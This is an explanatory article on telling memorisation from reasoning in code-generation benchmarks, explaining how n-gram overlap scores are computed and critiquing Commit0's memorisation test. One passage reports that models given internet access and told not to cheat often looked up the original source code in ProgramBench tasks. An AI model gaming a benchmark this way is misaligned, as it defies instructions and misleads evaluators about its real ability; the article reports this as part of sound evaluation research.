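# Memorisation versus reasoning in code-generation benchmarks: measuring n-gram overlap with reference implementations

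## Why benchmarks built from public code raise the question of recall

A code-generation benchmark is a fixed set of programming tasks that researchers use to measure how well a language model writes software. Many benchmarks take their tasks from open-source projects, whose code is public, and language models learn to program from the same projects. So when a model produces a working version of a well-known library, it may have worked the code out from the task description or reproduced code from its training data. One easy way to investigate this is to count how many short runs of tokens (n-grams) the model's code shares with the original. Interpreting that count is harder, and depends on how models learn and how benchmarks grade them.

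### Training on public code

A language model processes text as tokens, the small pieces into which software first splits the text. In code, a token is typically a name, an operator or a bracket, so `return x + 1` makes four, though the exact split varies between models. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, an early OpenAI model for code that was given extra tokens for runs of spaces. Code has so much indentation that this alone reduced the number of tokens by about 30%.

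During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's numerical parameters to make the actual next token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of tokens. The model writes code in the same way, by predicting one token after another.

A model trained to predict code can improve by learning general concepts, such as how loops work, or by storing particular files in its parameters. The training procedure does not distinguish between the two. Memorisation means that the model has stored specific training code and can therefore reproduce it.

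Code models are trained on very large amounts of public code. Codex was trained on 159 GB of Python, filtered from 54 million public repositories (project folders, usually with their history) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that the first version of The Stack, a public dataset for training code models, held 3.1 terabytes in 358 programming languages, and the second held about 900 billion tokens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes 10.6 trillion training tokens drawn from source files in public repositories, web text and mathematics.

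Model developers now train on the history of projects as well as their current code. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) describe an NVIDIA training recipe that uses 12.1 million pull requests (proposed changes, here ones that a project's maintainers accepted), whole repositories and sequences of edits. They filter this material against SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug fixes, and another benchmark that tests command-line work.

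Such filtering is difficult. Chopra (2026), in *Git History Is a Pangenome*, found that the past versions of the files in a typical repository add up to about 19 times the size of its present code, and that the median SWE-bench fix still appears in 18 later versions of the files it changed. The usual tool for removing near-duplicates keeps one version from each group, and that version may contain the fix. Earlier studies that Chopra cites found that models memorise a passage more readily the more often it recurs, but those studies looked at exact repeats, and nobody had measured the effect of near-copies.

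### From single functions to whole programs

HumanEval, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues released with Codex, shows the basic design. Each of its 164 problems gives the model a function's name and a short description of what the function should do. One problem asks for a function that adds one to every number in a list, so that 1, 2, 3 becomes 2, 3, 4. Each problem also has a reference implementation, which is human-written code that solves it, and a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the results. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems solved in a single attempt. The largest Codex model scored 28.8%. When it had 100 attempts at each problem and needed only one to succeed, it solved 70.2%.

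HumanEval problems take a few lines to solve, but later benchmarks use much larger tasks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses bug fixes and feature requests from 12 existing Python repositories. *Commit0* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) uses 54 Python libraries with the function bodies removed, which models must fill in. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) covers 200 complete programs, including the database SQLite and the video tool FFmpeg. The model gets a runnable copy of the program and its documentation, and must write source code that behaves the same way. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, October 2026) has 186 tasks in which the model starts with a written specification and an empty folder. The best of 13 models solved 67.7% of them.

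These benchmarks also use tests differently. Commit0 lets the model run the unit tests while it works, whereas E2E-SWE hides them until grading. Commit0 reports the share of unit tests that pass, while E2E-SWE reports pass@1 and gives no partial credit. A library that fails one test in a hundred therefore scores 99% on Commit0's measure and zero on E2E-SWE's. Ding and colleagues defend the stricter measure by arguing that one missing behaviour can leave a whole project unusable.

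The benchmarks all depend on public code, though HumanEval is a partial exception. Chen and colleagues wrote new problems for it by hand because GitHub already held solutions to other problem sets, including more than ten repositories of answers to problems from one programming-contest site. But they then published the problems with their solutions, so any model trained on later data may have seen both.

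Benchmarks that ask for bug fixes or whole programs are built from code that was already public. A real project supplies a solution known to work, often with documentation and tests, and nobody could write 200 programs like FFmpeg just for a benchmark. The median project in ProgramBench is 7.9 years old, so most of the projects predate the training of any current model. Ding and colleagues had engineers write new specifications and tests, but each of their tasks still starts from a public GitHub repository.

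Benchmark designers can stop a model from downloading the answer by cutting off its internet access, but this does not stop it from recalling code already stored in its parameters. Yang and colleagues tried leaving the internet on and telling models not to cheat. For three of the four models, a panel of language-model judges flagged between 20% and 36% of tasks, mostly for looking up the source code, though the judges often disagreed with one another. ProgramBench therefore runs offline, as does E2E-SWE.

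### Contamination, recall and convergence

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's tasks or solutions in a model's training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) compares it to giving students the questions and answers before a test. Even so, a model may retain almost nothing of a file it trained on, or memorise a function and still write a different one when a task calls for that function. Recall, the use of memorised code when answering a task, is narrower than contamination and is what matters for a score.

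Jimenez and colleagues thought in 2023 that models were unlikely to solve their tasks by reproducing newer versions of a repository. By February 2026 OpenAI had reported that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the problem text or the gold patch (the human-written change that serves as the correct answer) for certain tasks. This is good evidence of memorisation but weaker evidence of recall during the benchmark itself, because OpenAI got these results by having another model, which had the answers, probe for them over as many as 15 rounds of prompting.

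Shared text can also arise without copying. The obvious Python solution to the add-one problem is a single line, `return [i + 1 for i in l]`, and many programmers who have never seen HumanEval would write exactly that. Convergence is similarity that arises because the task, the interface or common style leaves few ways to write the code. Convergence is common in code. Chopra cites work by Gabel and Su, who found code largely redundant at the scale of one to seven lines, and by Lopes and colleagues, who classed 70% of GitHub files as clones. The clones could also lead to memorisation, since a model has had many chances to memorise a widely copied file.

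The same ambiguity arose with Codex. Chen and colleagues reported that fewer than 0.1% of its outputs appeared to match training code, and that the matches were common expressions and conventions that recurred throughout the data. They concluded that the model was predicting and had not retained specific code. This is plausible for common expressions, but prediction and retention are less distinct than they suggest, because a model also reproduces retained code by predicting it. They were also discussing the legal risks of their own company's product.

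Matching an arbitrary detail is much stronger evidence that a model is recalling code than matching something ordinary, such as a loop. In one of OpenAI's probes, about a change to the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the file, the function and a two-line comment from the original, word for word. The prompt had supplied a few of the comment's words, but not the sentence. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so no specification of behaviour would lead a model to that wording.

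Zhao and colleagues ask whether models are recalling libraries instead of reasoning about the specifications and tests, and add that many other coding benchmarks face the same question. Real work combines memory and reasoning, though researchers often present them as alternatives, which is fine as shorthand. Suppose a model has to write a parser for JSON, a common data format. It may follow a design learned from thousands of public projects, choose its own names, run the code, find that it mishandles an escaped quotation mark, and make a repair that, as far as anyone can tell, did not come from training.

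Programmers work this way too. Few of them derive binary search from scratch each time they need it, and this isn't considered a fault. On E2E-SWE, Claude Opus 5 took about 120 turns per task on average, so a single solution could involve remembering, adapting and debugging. It is easier to determine whether the model reproduced a particular text, and how much its success depended on doing so.

### Similarity as a grade and as a sign of copying

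Researchers compared generated code with reference implementations to grade it before they used the comparison to look for memorisation. Until unit tests became standard, some researchers required an exact match, while others used BLEU, a machine translation score that counts n-grams shared with a reference text, or CodeBLEU, a version adapted to code.

Measures of similarity to a reference implementation can score wrong code above correct code. *Can Language Models Replace Programmers?* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives two examples. In the first, the reference and the model's answer both filter a list of image files and behave identically, but one calls its loop variable `ip` and the other `image_path`. CodeBLEU gives the answer 58 out of 100. In the second, the reference and the model's answer are single lines that set up a component of a neural network and differ only in one number,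 64 against 176. The model's line is therefore wrong, yet it scores 77 on CodeBLEU and 98 on edit similarity, a measure of how few characters would have to change. Chen and colleagues had earlier found that Codex's incorrect answers to HumanEval often earned higher BLEU scores than its correct ones, so they ran the code to see whether it worked.

Unit tests also have faults, although they at least check what code does rather than how closely it resembles a reference. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench, that one of its models did not reliably solve. It found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. A model that recalls the original code will use the right name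 anyway. In a later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken, some because their tests were too limited to catch incomplete solutions. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, and it withdrew that recommendation.

Unit tests don't show where working code came from, so researchers have returned to text comparison to find out. Zhao and colleagues looked for shared runs of 10 tokens, Ding and colleagues for runs of 12. Researchers now treat high similarity, which once counted in a model's favour, as a reason to suspect copying. The method still has its old weaknesses. If a model copied the image-filtering line but renamed the loop variable, the comparison would understate the copying. The neural-network line might match because the surrounding project determines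 nearly all of it, or because the model had seen the original and got one number wrong.

Showing that a benchmark score is misleading because of high overlap therefore takes two separate arguments. The first must show that the model recalled the shared text rather than arriving at the same code independently, using evidence such as that a model which never saw the original would have written something else. The second must show that recall raised the score. A model that copied half a library might have been able to write that half unaided, in which case its score is about right, but if it passed only because of the copying, it would do worse on an unpublished library.

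## How an n-gram overlap score is computed

An n-gram overlap score is the number of n-grams that the generated code shares with the reference implementation, divided by the number of n-grams in one of the two pieces of code or in both together. Whoever runs the check must first decide which code to compare, what to treat as a token, how long the n-grams should be and which of these totals to divide by. Depending on these decisions, a copy of the Python function below with one variable renamed can score 0% or 100%.

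```python
def flatten(rows):
    for row in rows:
        if isinstance(row, list):
            yield from row
        else:
            logging.warning("skipped")
```

For each row in a collection, the function passes on the row's items if the row is a list and logs a warning otherwise. The function has 30 tokens, counting each name, keyword, punctuation mark and quoted string as one token and ignoring spaces and line breaks. Twelve of them are punctuation marks.

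### Pairing and cleaning the code

Generated code is easy to pair with reference code in Commit0 because the model fills in functions that already have a name and a place in a file. Zhao and colleagues list each library's public functions by identifier and compare each generated body with the reference body that has the same identifier. The identifier needs to include the file path as well as the name, since a large library may have dozens of functions called `get`.

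Comparing only public functions can miss memorised code. Commit0 treats a function as public if it has a docstring (a description at the top of the function) and deletes all private functions, so a model that needs a private helper must write one. The comparison ignores that helper, even if the model recalled the original word for word.

On E2E-SWE the model starts with an empty folder, so its files and functions need not correspond to those of the original project. Ding and colleagues therefore pool the n-grams from all the files and give the whole repository one score, so a recalled function still counts if the model put it in a different file. But each generated n-gram can match anywhere in the reference project, which makes chance matches more likely. The median reference project has about 7,400 lines. A single score also doesn't show where the matches are. In a repository that scores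 50%, half the code might be copied functions and the rest original, or every function might half match the reference.

The score should exclude text that the prompt supplied. A Commit0 prompt already contains each function's docstring and signature (the opening line with the name and arguments), so a model that leaves them in place has not recalled them. Suppose `flatten` had a 40-token docstring, a 6-token signature and a 24-token body, for a total of 70 tokens and 61 10-grams. A model that wrote an entirely different body would still match 37 of the 61, or 61%. Zhao and colleagues compare function bodies, which excludes the signature, but they do not say whether they remove the docstring, which in Python is formally part of the body.

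Comments can lower the score even when the code is copied exactly. If a model copies `flatten` exactly but adds an eight-token comment under the `for` line, only 12 of its 29 10-grams match, or 41%. Without the comment, all 21 match. But a matching comment can be the best evidence of recall, as with the Astropy comment that Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced for OpenAI. It is probably best to score the code without comments and look at the comments separately.

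### Splitting the code into tokens

Ding and colleagues use one code-aware tokeniser (the software that splits text into tokens) for every model, because scoring each model with its own tokeniser would mean measuring them in different units.

A tokeniser that splits only at spaces would treat `isinstance(row,` as a single token. It would split `flatten` into 14 tokens, giving five 10-grams instead of 21. Each 10-gram would cover about twice as much code, and changing a single bracket would alter a whole token.

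Most checks also normalise the text, removing differences the researcher considers unimportant. Broder did this long before language models, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, to look for near-copies among more than 30 million web pages. His method first reduces each document to a standard sequence of tokens, so pages that differ only in, say, formatting or capital letters become identical.

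*Winnowing* (Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken, 2003) describes the method behind MOSS, a service that looks for copying in programming assignments. One normalisation step it mentions replaces every variable name with the letter V, so renaming variables doesn't hide copying. The same step would catch a model that reproduced a memorised function with its variables renamed.

Normalising variable names turns `for row in rows:` into `for V in V:`, which then matches a large share of all the loops in Python. It also removes arbitrary names, which are some of the best evidence of recall. A check for memorisation may therefore need to compare the code both with and without its original names.

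### Counting the matches and dividing

The check then slides a window of n tokens along the code, one token at a time. With n = 10, the first window in `flatten` runs from `def` to the second `rows`, and the next runs from `flatten` to the colon after it. Code with L tokens has L − n + 1 windows, so `flatten` has 21 10-grams and 26 5-grams. A function with fewer than n tokens has no windows, so its score would be zero divided by zero. A study has to exclude such functions or adopt a special rule.

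Ding and colleagues move the window one token at a time and keep it within one file, so that no n-gram joins the end of one file to the beginning of another. Taking only every tenth window would require less computation, but Schleimer and colleagues point out that adding a single character at the start of a file shifts everything after it, so the original and edited files may have no selected windows in common.

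An overlap score needs a rule for counting repeated n-grams. Broder's example is the line "a rose is a rose is a rose", compared here with "a rose is a flower which is a rose". The first line contains six 3-grams, but only three are distinct, and each occurs twice. All three occur once in the second line.

The windows can be treated as a set, which ignores repeats, or as a multiset, which keeps them. As a set, the rose line has three 3-grams, all of them in the flower line, so it scores 100%. As a multiset, it has six 3-grams, but the flower line has only one copy of each, so three match and the score is 50%. Broder describes both options and notes that the set is more efficient while the multiset retains more information.

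Under the multiset rule, the count for each n-gram cannot exceed the number of times it occurs in the reference. Without this cap, a model that wrote the same common line 20 times would get 20 times the credit, even if the reference had the line once. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam, 2025) applies the cap for this reason when comparing generated functions with the human-written fixes in SWE-bench. Ding and colleagues also use multisets.

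The rule can be written as a formula. Let G be the multiset of n-grams in the generated code and R the multiset in the reference, with |G| and |R| their sizes. For every different n-gram, take the smaller of its count in G and its count in R, and add these up to get M, the number of matches. Three scores follow from M:

- Containment = M / |G|
- Overlap with the reference as denominator = M / |R|
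- Jaccard similarity = M / (|G| + |R| − M)

Containment is the share of the model's n-grams that also appear in the reference. Dividing the number of shared n-grams by |R|, the number of n-grams in the reference, instead gives the share of the reference that the model reproduced. Jaccard similarity, which Broder calls resemblance, divides the number of shared n-grams by the total number in the two pieces of code, counting shared n-grams once.

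Suppose a model writes 60 tokens that include all of a 30-token reference, uninterrupted. The output has 51 10-grams and the reference has 21. If no other 10-grams match, containment is 21/51, or 41%, although the model reproduced the reference in full. With the reference as denominator, the score is 21/21, or 100%. Jaccard similarity is 21/(51 + 21 − 21), also 41%.

If the lengths are reversed and a model writes 30 tokens, all from one part of a 60-token reference, containment is 100% and overlap with the reference as denominator is 41%. Jaccard similarity is still 41%, so it is the same whether a model copied the whole reference and added to it or copied half and stopped.

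The choice between containment and overlap with the reference as denominator depends on the purpose. Ding and colleagues found that models usually write much less code than the original project contains. A model that writes half as much code can match at most about half of the reference, even if it copies every line, so containment is better for detecting recall in such cases. But containment falls when a model surrounds recalled code with a lot of its own. A study can report both scores with almost no extra computation, since both use the same M.

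### How much one edit changes the score

Changing one token affects every window that includes it, which is n windows unless the token is near either end of the code. Suppose a model recalls `flatten` but writes `tuple` where the original has `list`, at token 17 of 30. Ten of the 21 10-grams include that token, so 11 still match and the score is 52%. Only five of the 26 5-grams include it, so 21 match and the score is 81%.

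Several small, evenly spaced edits lower the score much more. If the model keeps `list` but renames `row` to `r`, the code changes at tokens 8, 15 and 22. The longest unchanged stretch is then the last eight tokens, which is too short to contain a 10-gram, so the 10-gram score is 0% even though 90% of the tokens are unchanged. Eleven of the 26 5-grams still match, giving a 5-gram score of 42%. If the check replaces variable names with V, the two versions are identical and score 100% at any n.

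Renaming `row` lowers the score more than replacing `list` with `tuple`, even though the renaming doesn't change what the function does and the replacement makes it skip rows it should have passed on. The CodeBLEU examples in the previous section show the same pattern.

Small edits cause a further problem in bug-fixing benchmarks, where the correct function may differ from the faulty one by a token or two. A model that had memorised only the faulty version would score almost as well against the fix as a model that had memorised the fix itself. Liang, Garg and Moghaddam therefore also report a difference between two 5-gram scores:

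Δ5 = overlap with the fixed function − overlap with the buggy function

If the `tuple` version of `flatten` were the bug and the `list` version the fix, an exact copy of the fix would score 100% against the fix and 81% against the bug, a difference of 19 percentage points. An exact copy of the bug would give a difference of −19. A positive difference shows that the output is closer to the fix, but the model could have either memorised the fix or worked out the right correction.

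### Choosing n

With a small n, ordinary code produces many matches. The standard Python line for opening a file, `with open(path) as f:`, has eight tokens and therefore four 5-grams, and any two programs that use it with the same variable names will share all four. The line is too short to contain a 10-gram, but some common code is longer. Many Python classes that store a name begin with `def __init__(self, name):` followed by `self.name = name`, which together have 13 tokens and four 10-grams.

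With a large n, light edits can hide a copy. Changing one token in every ten removes all the matching 10-grams, while some 5-grams between the changes still match. Schleimer and colleagues recommend the smallest n that eliminates coincidental matches. They report a sharp threshold in plagiarism detection, below which matches are almost always uninteresting and above which they are almost always worth a look. Their n-grams are runs of characters, so their numbers do not apply to token n-grams. A sharp threshold is also less likely in a benchmark where the task prescribes many of the names.

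Researchers choose n largely by judgement. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built a filter that stops a model from writing n-grams that are common in its training data. They chose n = 10 after looking at examples, and acknowledge that the filter would block "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog." Zhao and colleagues use 10 and Ding and colleagues use 12, without giving reasons.

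The best-known value of n, 13, comes from the related task of searching training data for text that also occurs in benchmark questions, which model developers do so that they can remove or report it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, matched runs of words, ignoring punctuation and capitalisation. The run length varied by benchmark, up to a maximum of 13 "for performance reasons". That maximum was therefore chosen at least partly to limit computation, and was not a measured threshold for distinguishing copying from coincidence.

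Recent papers still use 13-grams. *Beyond Rephrasing* (2026), on synthetic textbooks for training models, rejects a document if it shares any 13-gram with a benchmark question, and acknowledges that this check misses paraphrases. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a Microsoft model, combines 13-grams with 7-grams and ignores a list of 13-grams that includes strings of multiple-choice options found in unrelated exams.

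Such a check can produce both false positives and false negatives, as happened with phi-1, an earlier model in the same series. *Textbooks Are All You Need* (2023) describes phi-1 as a small code model whose training included about 880,000 synthetic Python exercises. The researchers compared the descriptions in these exercises with those in HumanEval. Four of HumanEval's 164 problems shared a 13-gram with at least one exercise, and all four were false positives.

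In the example they give, the shared text is a 15-word sentence that defines the frequency of an integer as the number of times it appears in the list. The HumanEval problem asks for the greatest integer that occurs at least as many times as its own value. The exercise asks for the sum of the squares of the frequencies, so someone who had memorised it would still have to solve the HumanEval problem.

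The researchers then tried a looser comparison, using the structure of the code and a numerical representation of its meaning. Even at their strictest setting, 71 of the 164 problems had a close match among the exercises. With the 13-gram check, they had found nothing they counted as a real match.

An exercise can resemble a benchmark problem without leaking its answer, though, and the similar exercises had only a modest effect on the model's score. When the researchers removed 42,500 of them and retrained the model, it still solved 50.6% of HumanEval. When they removed 354,000, it solved 45.1%, and some of that drop may be due to having 40% fewer exercises to learn from.

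The phi-1 check compared training exercises with benchmark questions, whereas a recall check compares a model's output with the reference. In either check, a standard phrase can produce a long match without copying, and similar code written in different words can produce no match.

### Other measures of similarity

BLEU, the translation score from the previous section, computes capped containment for single tokens, 2-grams, 3-grams and 4-grams, multiplies the four results and takes the fourth root. It then lowers the score if the output is shorter than the reference. The version of `flatten` with `tuple` scores 0.91, and the version with `r` scores 0.72.

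Ippolito and colleagues count an output as memorised if its BLEU score against the true continuation is above 0.75. They chose a high threshold to get a reliable lower bound on memorisation. They found that every example above it was unambiguous, but that some text below it was also memorised. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) uses the same threshold for code. By that standard, a recalled `flatten` with `tuple` counts as a near-verbatim copy, while a recalled `flatten` with one renamed variable scores just below the threshold.

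Edit distance is the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other. Researchers usually divide it by a length and subtract the result from 1, so that identical texts score 1. Ippolito and colleagues divide by the length of the longer text, while Meeus and colleagues divide by the length of the original function, so two scores with the same name can differ.

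Edit distance tolerates scattered changes well but depends heavily on order. If a model copies two 30-token functions but swaps their order, 42 of the 51 10-grams still match (82%), while an edit-distance score can fall close to zero. The longest common substring, which Meeus and colleagues also use, is the longest unbroken run that both texts contain. It detects one long copied passage well but many short ones poorly.

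*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of code questions, test writing and refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour). The paper compares patches by computing the Jaccard similarity between the sets of lines they add, with spaces removed. One changed token makes a whole line count as different. A patch with all 100 lines of the gold patch plus 100 others scores only 0.5. The paper also compares the raw text of the patches, using a sequence comparison from Python's standard library. This text normally includes deleted lines and some surrounding code, which two patches to the same place will often share regardless of who wrote them.

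The following table compares these choices.

| Measure and where it appears | Denominator | Scores high when | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-grams per public function (Zhao and colleagues) | Not stated | A function has long unbroken matches | Copies with renamed variables; recalled private helpers |
| Capped 5-grams over the generated functions (Liang, Garg and Moghaddam) | Generated 5-grams | Many short phrases match, including idiom | Copies with edits every few tokens |
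| 12-gram containment per repository, code-aware tokeniser (Ding and colleagues) | Generated 12-grams | Long runs match anywhere in the project | Lightly edited copies; a small copied part in a large output |
| BLEU, threshold 0.75 (Ippolito and colleagues; Meeus and colleagues) | Generated n-grams, with a penalty for short output | The text is nearly the same throughout | Copies with frequent renaming; partial copies |
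| Jaccard similarity on added lines (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Different lines in either patch | Whole lines are identical | Lines with one changed token; copies inside longer patches |
| Edit distance (Ippolito and colleagues; Meeus and colleagues) | Length of the longer text, or of the original | The same text comes in the same order | Copied blocks in a new order |
| Longest common substring (Meeus and colleagues) | A length, to normalise the score | One long passage matches | Copying in many short pieces |

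None of these measures can detect a copy that keeps the logic but thoroughly changes the code. In an example from Meeus and colleagues, a model's function scored only 0.26 on BLEU against a function from its training data but behaved the same way on 80% of the test inputs. CodeBLEU is meant to detect such copies by also comparing the code's grammatical structure and how values pass between variables, but it does not run the code.

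The two edited versions of `flatten` show how much the measures can differ. Edit similarity and the longest unbroken run are computed over tokens here, though studies often use characters.

| Measure | `list` changed to `tuple` | `row` renamed to `r` |
|---|---|---|
| Edit similarity | 97% | 90% |
| BLEU | 0.91 | 0.72 |
| 5-gram containment | 81% | 42% |
| Jaccard similarity on lines | 71% | 33% |
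| Longest unbroken run, as a share of the function | 53% | 27% |
| 10-gram containment | 52% | 0% |
| 12-gram containment | 37% | 0% |

Raw scores from different studies are not comparable, partly because the studies use different n-gram lengths. If one study reports a 5-gram score of 40% and another a 12-gram score of 20%, the second score may well reflect more copying. Some studies score a function, while others score a patch or a whole repository. Studies also give models different amounts of the original code, which changes how much overlap to expect without any recall.

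The choice of measure can also change the size of the gap between two models. On the refactoring tasks in SWE Atlas, successful patches by Claude Opus 4.6 had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.51 with the gold patches, against 0.35 for GPT-5.4. On the sequence comparison, the averages were 0.68 and 0.61. For the same patches, the gap was more than twice as large on Jaccard similarity as on the sequence comparison.

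## The Commit0 test: functions copied whole or written differently

Zhao and colleagues published their Commit0 paper in December 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. It includes a short memorisation test that compares one model's functions with the originals. They conclude that memorisation is not a major factor in the results. Their main reason is that models passed few of the benchmark's tests, which was true in 2024 but isn't any more.

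### How Commit0 works

In a Commit0 task, the model starts from a Python library whose public functions have only a signature and a docstring, and whose private functions are missing. If the `flatten` function from the previous section belonged to one of the 54 libraries, the model might see this:

```python
def flatten(rows):
    """Yield the items of each row that is a list.

    Log a warning for any other row.
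    """
```

The model also gets the unit tests and a specification of the library's API, the functions and classes that other programs can use. Zhao and colleagues block access to the original repositories.

All this material narrows what the model can write. In `flatten`, the signature supplies two names and the docstring describes the logic. The remaining choices are mostly small, such as what to name the loop variable, how to check for a list and how to word the warning.

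Zhao and colleagues built an agent, a program that lets a model edit files and see the results. The agent first drafts the missing code, then revises it using a linter, a tool that checks code for style and likely mistakes without running it. Finally, it runs the unit tests and tries to fix any failures.

With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, this agent scored 6.12% on all the libraries after the first stage. On Commit0-Lite, a subset of 16 libraries, it scored 17.80% after the first stage and 29.30% after the third. OpenHands, an open-source agent that Zhao and colleagues also tried, scored higher, with 15.25% on all the libraries and 42.95% on the subset.

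The 29.30% figure may be slightly too high. The paper's introduction gives 26% instead, and averaging the paper's separate scores for the 16 libraries gives 26.1%. The same calculation for the first stage exactly matches the reported 17.80%, so the scores are evidently averages that count small and large libraries equally.

### The overlap test

To test for memorisation, Zhao and colleagues measured the 10-gram overlap between the functions Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and the originals. They plotted one dot per function, sorted by function length.

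The paper claims that a function's overlap tends to be either near-total or low, and that shorter functions are copied more often than longer ones. It also claims that memorisation is not a major factor overall, because the model passes so few unit tests.

The second claim is the least surprising, since a short function leaves the programmer fewer choices and would tend to match more often even without recall. The other two need more checking. Sorting functions into those the model copied and those it wrote itself makes sense if they really fall into two groups, but a 10-gram score can make them look more sharply divided than they are.

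### Why moderate similarity scores near zero

A 10-gram matches only if all ten of its tokens match. Suppose each token in the model's function matches the original with the same probability p, independently of the others. A whole 10-gram then matches with probability p¹⁰, which is also the function's expected overlap score. For n-grams, the expected score is pⁿ.

Zhao and colleagues do not make this calculation, and real code does not meet its assumption, but it gives a rough idea of how the score behaves:

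| Probability that a token matches | Expected 5-gram overlap | Expected 10-gram overlap | Expected 12-gram overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 89% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 54% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 28% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 7% |
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.02% |

A function that matches the original in four out of five tokens closely resembles it by most standards, yet its expected 10-gram score is only 11%. On the plot, it would appear near a function that shares almost nothing with the original.

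If the token-level similarity of 100 functions were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, there would be no real groups. But about 85 of the functions would have an expected 10-gram score below 20%, 13 would score between 20% and 80%, and two would score above 80%. A plot of these scores would appear to show a large group of "different" functions, a thin middle and a few "copies". With 5-grams, about 23 of the same functions would fall in the middle range.

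The low group in the Commit0 plot is weak evidence that the model wrote those functions in its own way. The model may have recalled some of them and renamed a variable, which can be enough to reduce a 10-gram score to zero, as in the previous section.

An even spread of similarity is a weaker explanation for the near-total group. Under the same assumption, a function needs a token-level match of about 98% to reach an expected score of 80%, and an even spread would put very few functions there. If the plot has many dots near the top, many of the model's functions were almost identical to the originals.

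Convergence is still a possible cause. The body of `flatten`, for example, has 24 tokens and therefore fifteen 10-grams. A model that had never seen the function could easily write the same loop, name the variable `row` because the argument is called `rows`, and check for a list with `isinstance`. If its version differed only in the text of the warning, 13 of the 15 would match, for a score of 87%.

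The independence assumption can make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose a 100-token function, which has 91 10-grams, differs from the original in ten tokens. If every tenth token differs, no 10-gram matches and the score is 0%. If the ten differing tokens are adjacent and in the middle of the function, 72 of the 91 10-grams match and the score is 79%. The formula gives 35% in both cases.

Two functions with the same number of changed tokens can end up in different groups on the plot, because renaming a variable scatters the changes through a function, while rewriting one branch of an `if` statement keeps them together. Very short functions are also a problem, because a body of exactly ten tokens contains a single 10-gram and can score only 0% or 100%.

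Someone with the data could easily check how much of the division comes from the choice of n by plotting the same functions again using 5-grams and edit distance. The division would be a property of the code if the functions still fell into two groups with few in between, but mostly a result of using 10-grams if many now fell in between.

### What a low pass rate can show

The third claim does not depend on the shape of the plot. If a model scores 6.12%, recall contributed at most 6.12 percentage points, however much code the model copied. This was enough to show that models in 2024 could not solve Commit0 from memory.

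A low score limits how many points could have come from recall, but recall could still account for any share of the score, up to 100%, just as it could with a high score. If every test that Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed depended on recalled code, its score without recall would be zero, and the 6.12% would be no evidence of its ability to build a library from a specification.

A low pass rate is also poor evidence that a model has memorised little, because one error in a library file that other files import can make hundreds of tests fail, including tests of functions that the model wrote correctly or copied exactly.

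Jinja, a widely used library for generating web pages and other text from templates, is a good example. In *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 copies rebuild it, with one copy managing others that wrote code in parallel. The team's code passed none of Jinja's tests with at most two writers, 47.7% with up to four and 66.5% with up to eight. The model's parameters were the same each time, so whatever it had memorised of Jinja was the same too.

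Running out of steps can have a similar effect. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (2026) gives results for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, working alone with a limit of 100 steps. The model passed every test for two simple libraries, cachetools and deprecated, in fewer than 50 steps each. On Jinja, it used 99 steps and passed no tests.

Researchers still cite low scores as evidence against memorisation. *ASAD* (2026), a paper on debugging agents, does so for Defects4J, a well-known collection of real bugs in Java programs. It argues that models which had memorised the fixes would repair nearly all the bugs, whereas the best result was 32.5%. But memorisation is rarely complete, and a model that remembered a third of the fixes and could repair no other bugs would also score about 33%.

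The paper also cites better evidence from earlier work, which found that newer models, including the families the paper tested, predict the text of such benchmarks about as well as they predict unseen code. This comparison checks for memorisation directly and does not depend on how many bugs the models fix.

### Commit0 scores since 2024

The cap already varied widely among the 2024 results. It was 6.12 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first drafts on all the libraries and 42.95 points for OpenHands on the 16-library subset. Scores on the subset have since risen so high that the cap rules out very little.

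| Result on Commit0-Lite | Average over libraries | Share of all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first stage (Zhao and colleagues) | 17.80% | Not given |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, third stage (Zhao and colleagues) | 29.30% or 26.1% | Not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one agent (Liu and colleagues) | 66.4% | 20.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, up to eight writers (Liu and colleagues) | 87.1% | 69.7% |
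| Qwen 3.6 Plus, better of a team run and a solo run on each library (Liu and colleagues) | 88.2% | 76.2% |

The two columns can differ widely because a few libraries have thousands of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 on its own did well on the libraries with few tests and badly on those with many, so it averaged 66.4% per library but passed only 20.7% of all tests. The cap on recall therefore depends on how a study adds up the results. If recall helps most with small, simple libraries, it will raise the average over libraries more than the share of all tests passed.

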